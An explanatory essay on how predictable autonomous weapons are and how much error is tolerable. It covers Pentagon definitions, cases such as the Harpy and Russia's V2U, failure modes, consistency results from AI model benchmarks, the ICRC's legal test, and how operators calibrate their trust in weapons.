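# Predictability and error tolerance in autonomous weapons

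## Autonomous weapons and the ways they fail

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles or destroying radars. Cheap cameras and small onboard computers have since widened the range of jobs. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack alone does not need the link.

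When the operator is taken out of the last steps, whoever launches the weapon has to judge beforehand whether its behaviour will be acceptable in circumstances nobody has yet seen. That judgement depends on predictability, which is how well a given user can say in advance what the weapon will do, including when and how it will fail. It also depends on error tolerance, the rate or amount of error that those responsible have decided to accept. Reliability, the probability that the weapon does its task correctly under stated conditions, is relevant to both but does not determine either.

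### What counts as autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Much of the debate uses terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the White House ordered the department to update in June 2026. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the weapons are.

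A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank them, time the shot, and steer to impact by itself. A "fire-and-forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew launches it in such a way that its seeker will probably find only the targets they chose. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to phrases common in the press: a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for full autonomy.

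The directive's term "specific groups" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt single tanks nearby, the directive does not make clear whether the operator still selected those targets.

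Hardware alone does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Altius drones, made by the American firm Anduril, can carry out an entire attack unaided, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The drones are therefore reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons, but a change of settings or orders that outsiders couldn't see could make them autonomous.

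### One engagement, step by step

Israel's Harpy, which dates from around the early 1990s, is the simplest example of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead inside. It is built to circle over an area and dive on any radar it finds.

At activation, before launch, the crew choose where the Harpy will search and which kinds of radar it will look for. This stage involves most of the human judgement, as the crew have to consider what else in the area emits radar signals, who lives nearby, and how long their information will stay accurate. After launch, no human action is needed. The seeker detects a radar emission, and the onboard computer classifies it by comparing the signal with stored descriptions of enemy radars. If the signal matches, the Harpy selects that emitter as its target, dives and explodes.

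Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the American definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) groups it with weapons that make the final choice of target within limits people set in advance, rather than with weapons that roam over wide areas. The two descriptions are compatible. The crew know that the Harpy will strike something that emits signals like an enemy radar's, but not which radar it will strike, when, or who will be nearby.

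Other designs give a person control again at later steps. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the targets. In a supervised one, the operator can stop the engagement between selection and impact. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires the weapon itself to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

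Automated air defence systems can operate under human supervision. In a system such as the American Patriot, radar detects an approaching object and software classifies it from the way it flies. In automatic operation, the system can then assign and launch an interceptor while the crew watch. The directive exempts supervised weapons of this type from its special senior review when they protect crewed bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided that the targets are objects and not people. The speed of these attacks is the reason for automating the defence, but it also limits the crew's control, because a crew with eight seconds to overrule the software can do less than a crew with two minutes.

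A third case is the loss of the radio link. Suppose an operator flies a drone towards a truck and marks it on the screen, and then jamming cuts the connection. An ordinary drone drifts off or crashes, but one with "last-mile" software keeps the truck in view of its camera and flies into it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target in this way, and Wood and colleagues cite a module from the Ukrainian maker TAF Drones that does the same. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator chose the truck. But nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls alongside, and under the rule "break off or ask", the weapon can only break off because it cannot reach the operator.

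If the link fails early, some drones can continue to the area where the target should be and search for it there. Depending on how closely the operator specified the target, the drone may then be selecting the target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon from that point in the flight. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described this kind of search and warned that, over a 200-kilometre flight without a link, a system error could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

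### Russia's V2U

Of present-day weapons, commentators most often cite Russia's V2U, a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. Recovered examples contained a good camera, a computing module from the American company Nvidia, and a solid-state drive that could hold pictures of the terrain for navigation when jamming blocks satellite signals.

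Those facts are about the V2U's hardware. The claim that it searches for and selects targets by itself comes from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, and much of the detail about its use comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who works closely with the armed forces. Both have examined wreckage, but both are on Ukraine's side of the war. The hardware is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it. Early V2Us also carried a mobile-data modem through which a pilot could steer. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 Beskrestnov reported a third captured V2U with no modem, and so no communication link. Without a link, a remote pilot could not have steered it, but it could still have followed a route to an aim point that someone programmed before take-off.

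*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. CSIS sets a high standard, however, requiring a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and decide how to strike. A much simpler weapon can meet the American definition, as the Harpy did.

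An attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides better evidence of machine selection. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent a drone towards a particular petrol station and software chose the target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building, exploded and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists said that unencrypted data on a recovered computing module included code for the classes of object the system could recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This code is stronger evidence than a missing antenna, but it also reached the public through Ukrainian investigators, and press accounts do not firmly identify the drone as a V2U.

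*Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that both armies had until then used AI in drones only to hit targets an operator had chosen. That is probably too simple. In May 2026, several weeks before the Zaporizhzhia attack, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quoted a weapons analyst on Ukraine's Hornet drones, which fly to an approximate area more than 100 miles away and then use AI to find and home in on Russian military targets.

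### Why these weapons fail

The U.S. Department of Defense defines failure as any real or perceived loss of a weapon's intended function, and lists many possible causes. People may make mistakes, such as entering the wrong search area, or misread a display and believe the weapon is in a different mode. Parts can malfunction, code can contain errors, and communications can degrade. The enemy may jam signals, "spoof" them (send false ones), use decoys, break into the software, or tamper with components before they reach the factory. Failures can also result from battlefield situations that nobody anticipated.

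The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted a nearly identical list from the directive's first version in November 2012, before learned image recognition had become a common component of small drones. That technology adds a cause of failure, misclassification, which the directive does not name separately. Developers show a program many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its labels agree with theirs. The finished program will then label any picture, including one unlike everything in the training set. Because nobody wrote a rule for "tank", the program can label a tractor as a tank while running as its makers built it, and there may be no faulty line of code to find.

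How often this happens depends heavily on the training pictures. Wood and colleagues take the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that these frames amount to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and ask whether so little is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and the people in them. Running time is a crude measure, since well-chosen stills can show a wider range of conditions than hours of similar video. It matters more whether the pictures include the snow, smoke, camouflage and civilian traffic that the missile will encounter, which can't be determined from the number of frames.

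It can also be hard to tell misclassification from a human choice. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2U drones struck vehicles near a parcel depot, and people at a market, in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones selected them without human help. The software may be unable to distinguish some military targets from civilian ones, or its makers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides drive them. Retraining might fix the first problem, but the second would be a human decision that the weapon carried out as intended. An observer on the ground would see the same damage in either case.

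### Wrongful engagements and missed targets

Autonomous weapons make two kinds of error. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that the user did not intend, or was not permitted, to attack. A missed target is a failure to engage something the weapon was meant to engage. An air-defence battery can kill people through either error, by shooting down an airliner or by letting a missile through to a ship.

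Adjusting a weapon to reduce wrongful engagements often increases missed targets, and vice versa. If recognition software scores every vehicle from 0 to 1 for its likeness to a tank, and the weapon attacks anything above 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.95 will spare more tractors but also miss more camouflaged tanks. A single accuracy figure, such as "right 95 per cent of the time", is therefore of little use to a commander who needs to know which errors make up the other 5 per cent.

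An autonomous weapon can miss its target and hit something else in the same attack. According to the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack, the drone missed the propane tanks and killed three people who were apparently not its targets. The drone's steering failed, but its image recognition may have worked correctly.

### Two meanings of "fault tolerance"

In engineering, fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working safely when one of its parts fails. Examples include a second navigation sensor and a timer that makes a munition harmless if its computer stops responding. Engineers can test fault tolerance by deliberately breaking components and watching the result.

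In policy discussions, error tolerance can also mean how many mistakes people are willing to accept, which is a decision for commanders, officials or legislators. A U.S. Department of Defense directive includes such a decision in its definition of failure, where minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The directive doesn't give a number for "acceptable", but it specifies that minimising failure does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

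A weapon can be highly error-tolerant in the engineering sense and still make more errors than anyone should accept. Three backup computers running the same recognition software will all misidentify the same tractor as a tank. A fragile weapon with no backups, on the other hand, might be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea. Last-mile software, which lets a drone continue its mission after losing its link, shows how these two meanings of error tolerance can be confused. Wood and colleagues describe it as a "fail-safe" because the mission survives the loss of the link, but for a civilian near the target, the safe response would be to abandon the attack. Engineers can build either response, and choosing between them means deciding which error matters more.

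The main subject here is error tolerance as a human decision. Error tolerance as an engineering property matters where it changes how often or how badly a weapon errs. Anyone making that decision about a particular weapon needs to know whether the people who use it can foresee what it will do, and how much error they should accept.

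## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so a missile that always misses in heavy rain is predictable to a crew who know about the fault.

A weapon can be reliable, deterministic or explainable and still surprise the people who launch it, though people debating weapons often confuse these properties with predictability.

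### Reliability, determinism and explainability

A reliable weapon can still fail unpredictably. Suppose a loitering munition identifies its target correctly in 990 of 1,000 trials, and nobody can find anything that the ten failures have in common. Its crew can't tell whether it will fail on the next flight. Suppose a second munition has a seeker that never works in fog. It would be unreliable in a foggy country, but its crew would know when not to use it.

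A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A trained image-recognition program can be deterministic, returning the same score each time it processes the same picture. A weapon's crew still can't predict the score, because the weapon's camera will take the picture after launch, from an angle and in light that nobody chose. By contrast, artillery shells from the same gun scatter at random, but gunners know from firing tables how wide the scatter will be. *Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, criticises engineers who treat "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, and places determinism at the top of a scale of predictability. That ranking makes sense where engineers know the inputs in advance, but the users of an autonomous weapon usually don't.

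Explainability differs from predictability in that it concerns the reasons for a weapon's behaviour. After a drone has struck a greenhouse, investigators might work out that low sun on wet glass produced edges like those of an armoured vehicle, which would explain an attack that nobody predicted. A crew who have watched a classifier fail over snow in fifty trials can predict that it will fail there again without knowing why.

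### Holland Michel's three senses

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in the place where they use it. Predictability of effects is how well they can anticipate the consequences of those actions.

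A weapon can be more predictable technically than operationally. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on radars, is technically predictable if its seeker matches signals over a battlefield as accurately as it did on the test range. Its operational predictability is lower because its crew don't know which radar it will strike or when. They may know even less about the effects, which depend on who is standing near the radar and what else the explosion damages.

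Better engineering mostly improves technical predictability. The crew launch the Harpy to find radars they have not located, so even a perfect seeker would leave them just as unsure which radar it will find. They can reduce that uncertainty by choosing a smaller search area or a shorter flight, but the Harpy will then find fewer targets. To predict the effects of an attack, they need information about the people and buildings in the area, which a better seeker would not provide.

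Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that a weapon's predictability varies with its surroundings and with how well the people involved understand the system, and that predictability cannot be measured universally. A test report can therefore describe a weapon's technical predictability, but the effects of the surroundings and of people's understanding have to be judged again for each operation.

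### A missile, a dog and an opaque machine

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood tests these distinctions with three cases. In the first, a crew fires an anti-radiation missile into an area with both military and civilian transmitters. Such missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell whether it is military. If the strongest source is civilian, the missile attacks it. Wood argues that the missile is still reliable and predictable, and that it has "predictably misbehaved" because negligent people used it in the wrong place.

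That correctly describes the missile's technical predictability, but whether the crew were negligent depends on whether they knew, or could have found out, about the civilian transmitter. Suppose an airport switches on a backup radar two minutes after launch. The missile follows the same rule and makes the same wrongful engagement, but the crew could not have foreseen it. Someone who knows the rule a weapon follows can predict its actions only if they also know what the rule will apply to.

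In the second case, a dog's owner can easily foresee what it will do, but a stranger cannot. The dog is the same, so the difference in predictability comes from what each person knows. The same gap exists between the engineers who spent years on a weapon and the conscript who receives it after a week's training. If only the engineers take part in the trials, the results may show how well engineers can predict the weapon but give little evidence of how well the conscript can.

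Wood's third case is the opaque system, whose inner workings nobody can follow. Some critics hold that opacity makes a system inherently unpredictable. Wood replies that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, and that both can be highly reliable. Opacity makes surprises possible, but not necessarily common. This is a good answer to anyone who infers unreliability from opacity alone, but a weaker defence of predictability in unfamiliar conditions. An opaque system's past record gives its users an error rate only for the conditions in which it was used. When conditions change, they cannot use knowledge of its workings to judge whether that rate will hold. Dog handlers partly make up for this with long experience of how dogs go wrong, but few soldiers have comparable experience with image classifiers.

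### Does reliability belong to the weapon alone?

Wood concludes from cases like these that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user, not whether it is reliable in general. A rifle jams more often in a desert than in a temperate forest, and a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech will have fewer jams than a novice. Snow glare can hinder an optical sensor that worked well an hour earlier. An autonomous weapon also depends on the people who maintain it, load it and respond to enemy jamming, so a laboratory score leaves out much of what determines its performance.

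It is hard to dispute that reliability depends on the task and conditions, and the usual definition already includes the words "under stated conditions". Its dependence on users is less straightforward, because users can reduce errors in two ways. The marine who cleans the rifle makes it jam less often, and so makes it more reliable in the desert. A commander who keeps a missile away from civilian transmitters changes which missions it flies but not how it works, using a prediction to avoid conditions in which it would do harm. Wood treats reliability as dependent on the user largely because he thinks reliability requires predictability, but testers can measure the two more easily if they keep them separate.

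General scores are also more useful than his argument implies. A rifle that jams on every third shot in a clean laboratory is unlikely to do better in a sandstorm, so an army can reject it without testing every combination of soldier and climate. An army can conclude much less from a good laboratory score, because sand, glare or an untrained crew can still make the weapon perform badly.

Assigning reliability to the user as well as the weapon also carries a risk, because a manufacturer could answer every failure by saying that a competent crew would have avoided it. To guard against that, the buyer would need the manufacturer to state beforehand what a competent crew can be expected to know, and to show that ordinary crews can learn it.

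### Two systems in the snow

Suppose system A errs in 10 per cent of missions flown in snow and never errs elsewhere. If 20 per cent of missions are flown in snow, A errs in 2 per cent of missions overall (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). System B errs in 1 per cent of missions, with no pattern that anyone can find. A errs twice as often as B, but its operators can avoid its errors by not flying it in snow.

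Over 1,000 missions, A makes 20 errors and B makes 10, so B is more reliable. But an operator who knows that A makes its errors in snow can withhold it in those conditions, and A then flies 800 missions without error. Withholding B in snow would also rule out 200 missions, but it would prevent only about two of its ten errors. The error rate on the remaining missions would still be 1 per cent, and the operator could avoid all of B's errors only by not using it.

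| Over 1,000 planned missions | Missions flown | Expected errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| A in all weather | 1,000 | 20 |
| A, withheld in snow | 800 | 0 |
| B in all weather | 1,000 | 10 |
| B, withheld in snow | 800 | 8 |
| A in clear weather, B in snow | 1,000 | 2 |

An armed force that owned both systems could do better than with either alone. The last row shows that the force would fly every mission and expect two errors.

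A is better than B only if the operator acts on the pattern. The operator also has to recognise snow in time, and a storm may begin after launch. If the operator spots and cancels 90 per cent of the snow missions, A flies 20 missions in snow by mistake and makes about two errors. If the operator cancels fewer than about 56 per cent of them, A has a higher error rate per flight than B.

Cancelling the 200 missions also has a downside. A crew photographing a bridge can wait for better weather, but if the job is to shoot down missiles aimed at a town, withholding the system a fifth of the time could kill more people than B's errors would. So the more predictable weapon is not always the better choice. Its advantage over B is that the operator can decide which errors to avoid and what to give up in exchange.

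The example also assumes that the pattern is real and complete. It is hard to show by testing that the weapon never errs elsewhere, and the pattern may change from one winter to the next.

### What makes a weapon less predictable

A pattern most often breaks down because the surroundings are unfamiliar. Spazian and colleagues list the usual problems with an autonomous system's input data: the data may be incomplete, of poor quality, false, or different from the data used in development. Testing cannot cover every such problem in a complex environment. A weapon tested in open farmland may encounter burnt-out vehicles, laundry on a line and smoke from a rubbish fire in the first town it enters. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, reporting on a UNIDIR study of such data problems, points out that designers must accept some future error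 without knowing exactly what it will be.

Learned classifiers make a weapon's behavior harder to predict in new conditions. An engineer can read a hand-written rule, such as "attack the strongest radio source", and work out what it implies in a place where nobody has tried the weapon, but a trained classifier has no such rule to read. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons built on such models may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Users can find a classifier's weaknesses by trial, as with System A, but only in the conditions they try.

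Interactions between systems add surprises that tests of single weapons will miss. Suppose that each drone in a group searches for hot engines. The first drone hits a truck and sets it on fire, and the second attacks the fire while people are pulling the driver out. Both drones have behaved as they did in tests. Spazian and colleagues describe such hidden interactions and feedback loops as a source of unintended risk, especially in swarms and in systems that rely on machine learning. Adding backup components does not necessarily help, because they can make the whole system more complex. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* lists "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for disasters in which no one does anything wrong, among the causes of failure.

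An enemy also has reasons to make a weapon behave unexpectedly. Decoys, camouflage and false signals all change the weapon's inputs, and their designers will look for the inputs that cause the most harm. Consistency is a disadvantage here because the enemy can also learn how the weapon behaves. An enemy who knows that an anti-radiation missile goes for the strongest emitter can set up a powerful decoy, and one who notices that System A stays on the ground in snow can move when it snows. Unlike ordinary wear or weather, an enemy adapts, so a failure rate measured before the enemy has studied the weapon may be too low afterwards.

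Software updates can make what users have learned about a weapon outdated. An update that improves a classifier's average score may still make it worse at a particular task. If an update fixed System A's errors in snow but introduced errors at dusk, operators relying on their experience with the old version would still withhold it in snow and use it at dusk. They would need new tests and training to predict its behavior as well as they could before the update.

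Several of these causes tend to occur together. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the fragility of current AI models is most dangerous in the conditions where autonomy is most useful, such as when communications are lost. Jamming is a main reason for letting a weapon finish an attack alone, but it also cuts off the operator who might have noticed that something was wrong.

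### How consistent are current AI models?

Outsiders have little data on how consistently autonomous weapons behave. Cummings (2026) notes that armed forces are not open about performance problems. But researchers have measured consistency in general AI models, which answer questions, write code and operate other software.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when credit required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers across the test, and extra reasoning time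 helped much less on visual tasks than with text.

The visual result is the most relevant to weapons that choose targets by camera, but it does not give an error rate for those weapons. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the questions are harder for models than a random sample of easy pictures.

Other tests show that a system's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran AI agents twice on the same 278 tasks of operating a computer interface. One model passed 52.5 per cent of the tasks in each run, but 17.3 per cent of the tasks had a different result the second time. About 24 went from pass to fail and as many from fail to pass. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of any model from run to run but the least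 consistent results on individual tasks.

Some models fail in much more regular ways than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89 per cent of the tasks but scored 17.60 per cent on the measure of succeeding every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 per cent of single attempts and scored 46.89 per cent on the every-time measure. If Astra's failures were spread randomly across tasks, its chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 0.002 per cent. Its failures must therefore cluster heavily in certain tasks, much as System A's cluster in snow. A user who could identify those tasks beforehand could avoid giving them to Astra.

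Many models can also fail on the same tasks. In the vision test *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. Counting was the worst category, where all eight failed the same 61.8 per cent of items. A user could foresee trouble with counting but could not avoid it by switching to another of the eight.

Consistency is different from predictability, though the two are easy to confuse in results like these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures them separately. Its consistency score is calculated by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and averaging the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System B scores 0.96, since *p* is 0.99 on every mission. System A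 scores 1 in clear weather and 0.64 in snow, which averages to 0.93 over all its missions. B is therefore more consistent, even though A's errors are the ones an operator can avoid, by not using it in snow.

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability by whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. This is narrower than whether a user can foresee the model's behaviour, but it could matter for weapons, because a weapon that gave a low confidence score before a likely mistake could break off an attack. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that stated confidence had moved closer to actual success rates. Confidence scores had become better at separating successes from failures on a customer-service test, but not noticeably on a test of general research tasks. Consistency had improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Results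 varied between runs even with the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words turned off, because the servers carried out the arithmetic slightly differently.

These figures cannot replace tests of a weapon. According to Cummings, the vast majority of AI in weapons today still follows hand-written rules, although developers are working to add learned systems. A small classifier on a drone does a different job from a model that issues refunds or repairs code. Most of the tests behind these figures repeat the same task under nearly the same conditions, whereas a weapon is never used in exactly the same scene twice, and Rabanser and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks. The findings still give a buyer reason to ask for results broken down by condition and by repeated trial, since a system with a steady overall error rate can produce individual results that nobody could have foreseen.

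### Predictability as a legal test

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It reasoned that an attacker must direct an attack at a military target and limit its effects, and can do neither with a weapon whose effects are unknown.

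The proposal concerns effects, the last of Holland Michel's three senses, and covers a weapon's use as well as its design. The same weapon could therefore be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A Harpy might pass the test over open sea, where the only radars are on warships, but fail it over a port with civilian radars.

Critics object that "sufficiently" has no agreed measure, and research for UNIDIR supports this. When UNIDIR published Holland Michel's study, it acknowledged in *Mystery Machines* that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce appropriate levels of predictability. The study's recommendations included developing standard metrics, according to the summary in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. A year later, what counts as "sufficient" predictability was still under discussion at a UNIDIR event for diplomats (UNIDIR,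 2021). *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, points out that states also attach different meanings to the terms themselves.

Supporters of the ICRC's approach can reply that the laws of war already require commanders to take "feasible" precautions and not to cause "excessive" civilian harm, though no treaty defines either term numerically. The required level of predictability might also reasonably differ between weapons. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* predicts that states will treat the trustworthiness of military AI as a matter of degree, depending on what a system is for and what would happen if it went wrong. On that view, a single number for every weapon would be a mistake even if states could agree on one.

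The reply is persuasive against the demand for a universal figure, but it leaves a harder question about what "predicted" means. Under the ICRC's wording, System B might be lawful or unlawful depending on the answer. Its users can predict very accurately that about ten missions in every thousand will go wrong, but not which ten. B passes if a reliable error rate is enough, but fails if users must be able to foresee the circumstances of each failure, even though it makes half as many errors as A does in all weather. The word "explained" raises a similar difficulty for A, whose operators know that it fails in snow but may not know why. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36 accepts that a legal requirement to explain would rule out some kinds of system, and regards that as one of the requirement's purposes. A government that wanted to keep A would have to argue that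 knowing when not to use it is a sufficient explanation.

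## How consistent behaviour affects operators' trust

A crew who know that their weapon fails in snow will avoid those failures only if they act on what they know, which depends partly on how much they trust the weapon. If they trust it too much, they may launch it into a snowstorm anyway, and if they trust it too little, they may keep it on the ground on a clear day when it would have worked.

In a 2004 review that is still influential, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as launching the weapon or accepting its choice of target. People can rely on a system they distrust. For example, a gunner with eight seconds to stop a missile may use a doubtful radar because there is nothing else.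 Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

Operators' over-trust in the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings.

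*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, as an example of under-trust. By this account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. But the U.S. Navy's inquiry found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. If the crew misread their displays, trusting Aegis more would not have helped.

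### Measuring calibration case by case

Average acceptance and accuracy rates can't show whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Suppose a target-recognition system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and the operator accepts 90. The operator may have rejected exactly the ten wrong ones. But an operator who accepted all ten wrong recommendations and rejected ten right ones would have the same acceptance rate, and the result would be ten wrongful engagements and ten missed targets.

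Researchers compare reliance with performance case by case. They give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record whether each person follows each piece. Kahn and colleagues count following wrong advice as "automation bias" and rejecting correct advice as "algorithm aversion". A person with calibrated trust would rarely do either.

This method requires a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that it suits "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and that researchers often misapply it to problems that are not fully defined. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a small-world question. Whether to attack a truck parked beside a clinic depends not only on what the truck is, but also on what the strike is for, what else the commander could do, and how much civilian harm would be excessive.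 An operator could have perfectly calibrated trust in the software's identification of the truck and still be wrong to attack it.

### Trust in behaviour and trust in values

Heather Roff and David Danks argue in *"Trust but Verify"* (2018) that predictability supports only one kind of trust, and that war demands another. They explain the distinction most plainly in their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. "Thin" trust means knowing what something will do, which works in known contexts. "Thick" trust means knowing why it behaves as it does, so people can anticipate its behaviour in new contexts. For example, a soldier who knows that her partner would never abandon a wounded comrade can guess what he will do in a building neither has entered before.

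Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, because a rifle has no reasons for what it does. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battlefields change quickly and training cannot cover every situation. An autonomous weapon that adapts to its surroundings is like neither a rifle nor a fellow soldier. It may do new things even in familiar places, so its users will struggle to predict it. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they cannot work out its reasons as they would a comrade's. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

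The slides describe weapons that recognise changes of context and plan beyond the immediate goal, and which probably do not exist yet. The Harpy, which matches radar signals against a stored list, is much closer to what the slides call equipment.

The claim that users cannot know a weapon's reasons is too strong for some designs. If a crew know that the software abandons an attack whenever its confidence falls below 0.95, they know something like its disposition, and they can expect restraint even where the weapon is untested. That expectation is only as reliable as the confidence score, however, and a score that is accurate over farmland may be badly wrong in a town.

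### When predictability is enough

One reply to Roff and Danks is that bounded tasks don't call for thick trust. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats trust as holding certain expectations of a system's behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality. A ship's crew using an automatic gun against incoming missiles need to know how often it misses, what it mistakes for a missile, and when to switch it off. They don't need to ask about the gun's values, because the people who decided where and when to switch it on have already made the value judgements.

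Roff and Danks accept part of this. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems*, a discussion card that British defence researchers helped to produce for project teams, reports their view that trust based on predictability may be appropriate for simple autonomous tools. The dispute is about how many military tasks are bounded, and for how long they stay that way. A fishing boat can sail into a stretch of sea that was empty when the crew activated the gun. A drone that loses its link and begins searching for a new target is no longer doing the task its operator intended.

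The reply therefore holds where people can enforce the bounds, for example by limiting the weapon's flight time and search area so tightly that little can change before it finishes. It is much weaker for a weapon that spends an hour looking for vehicles near a town. In that case, the decision not to attack matters as much as the accuracy of an attack, and the crew can learn little about that decision from a record of hits.

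### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat opaque autonomous systems somewhat as they treat military dogs. Wood starts from research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that everyday words for trust fall into two groups: performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (ethical, sincere). A system that often holds fire to protect civilians may deserve less performance trust as a means of destroying targets, but more moral trust. Asking which of two weapons is "more trustworthy" leaves unclear which kind of trust is meant.

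Wood attributes handlers' trust in their dogs to familiarity, which gives them a sense of when an animal is likely to misbehave. In Wood's proposal, an AI system's handler would gain the same familiarity by joining it during training, learning what data it was trained on, watching its mistakes, and trying to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would judge whether conditions were safe enough to "take off the leash", halt the strike if they weren't, and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. Roff and Danks had already suggested a specialist handler, along with training the weapon alongside its whole unit and changing how armed forces develop and buy such systems.

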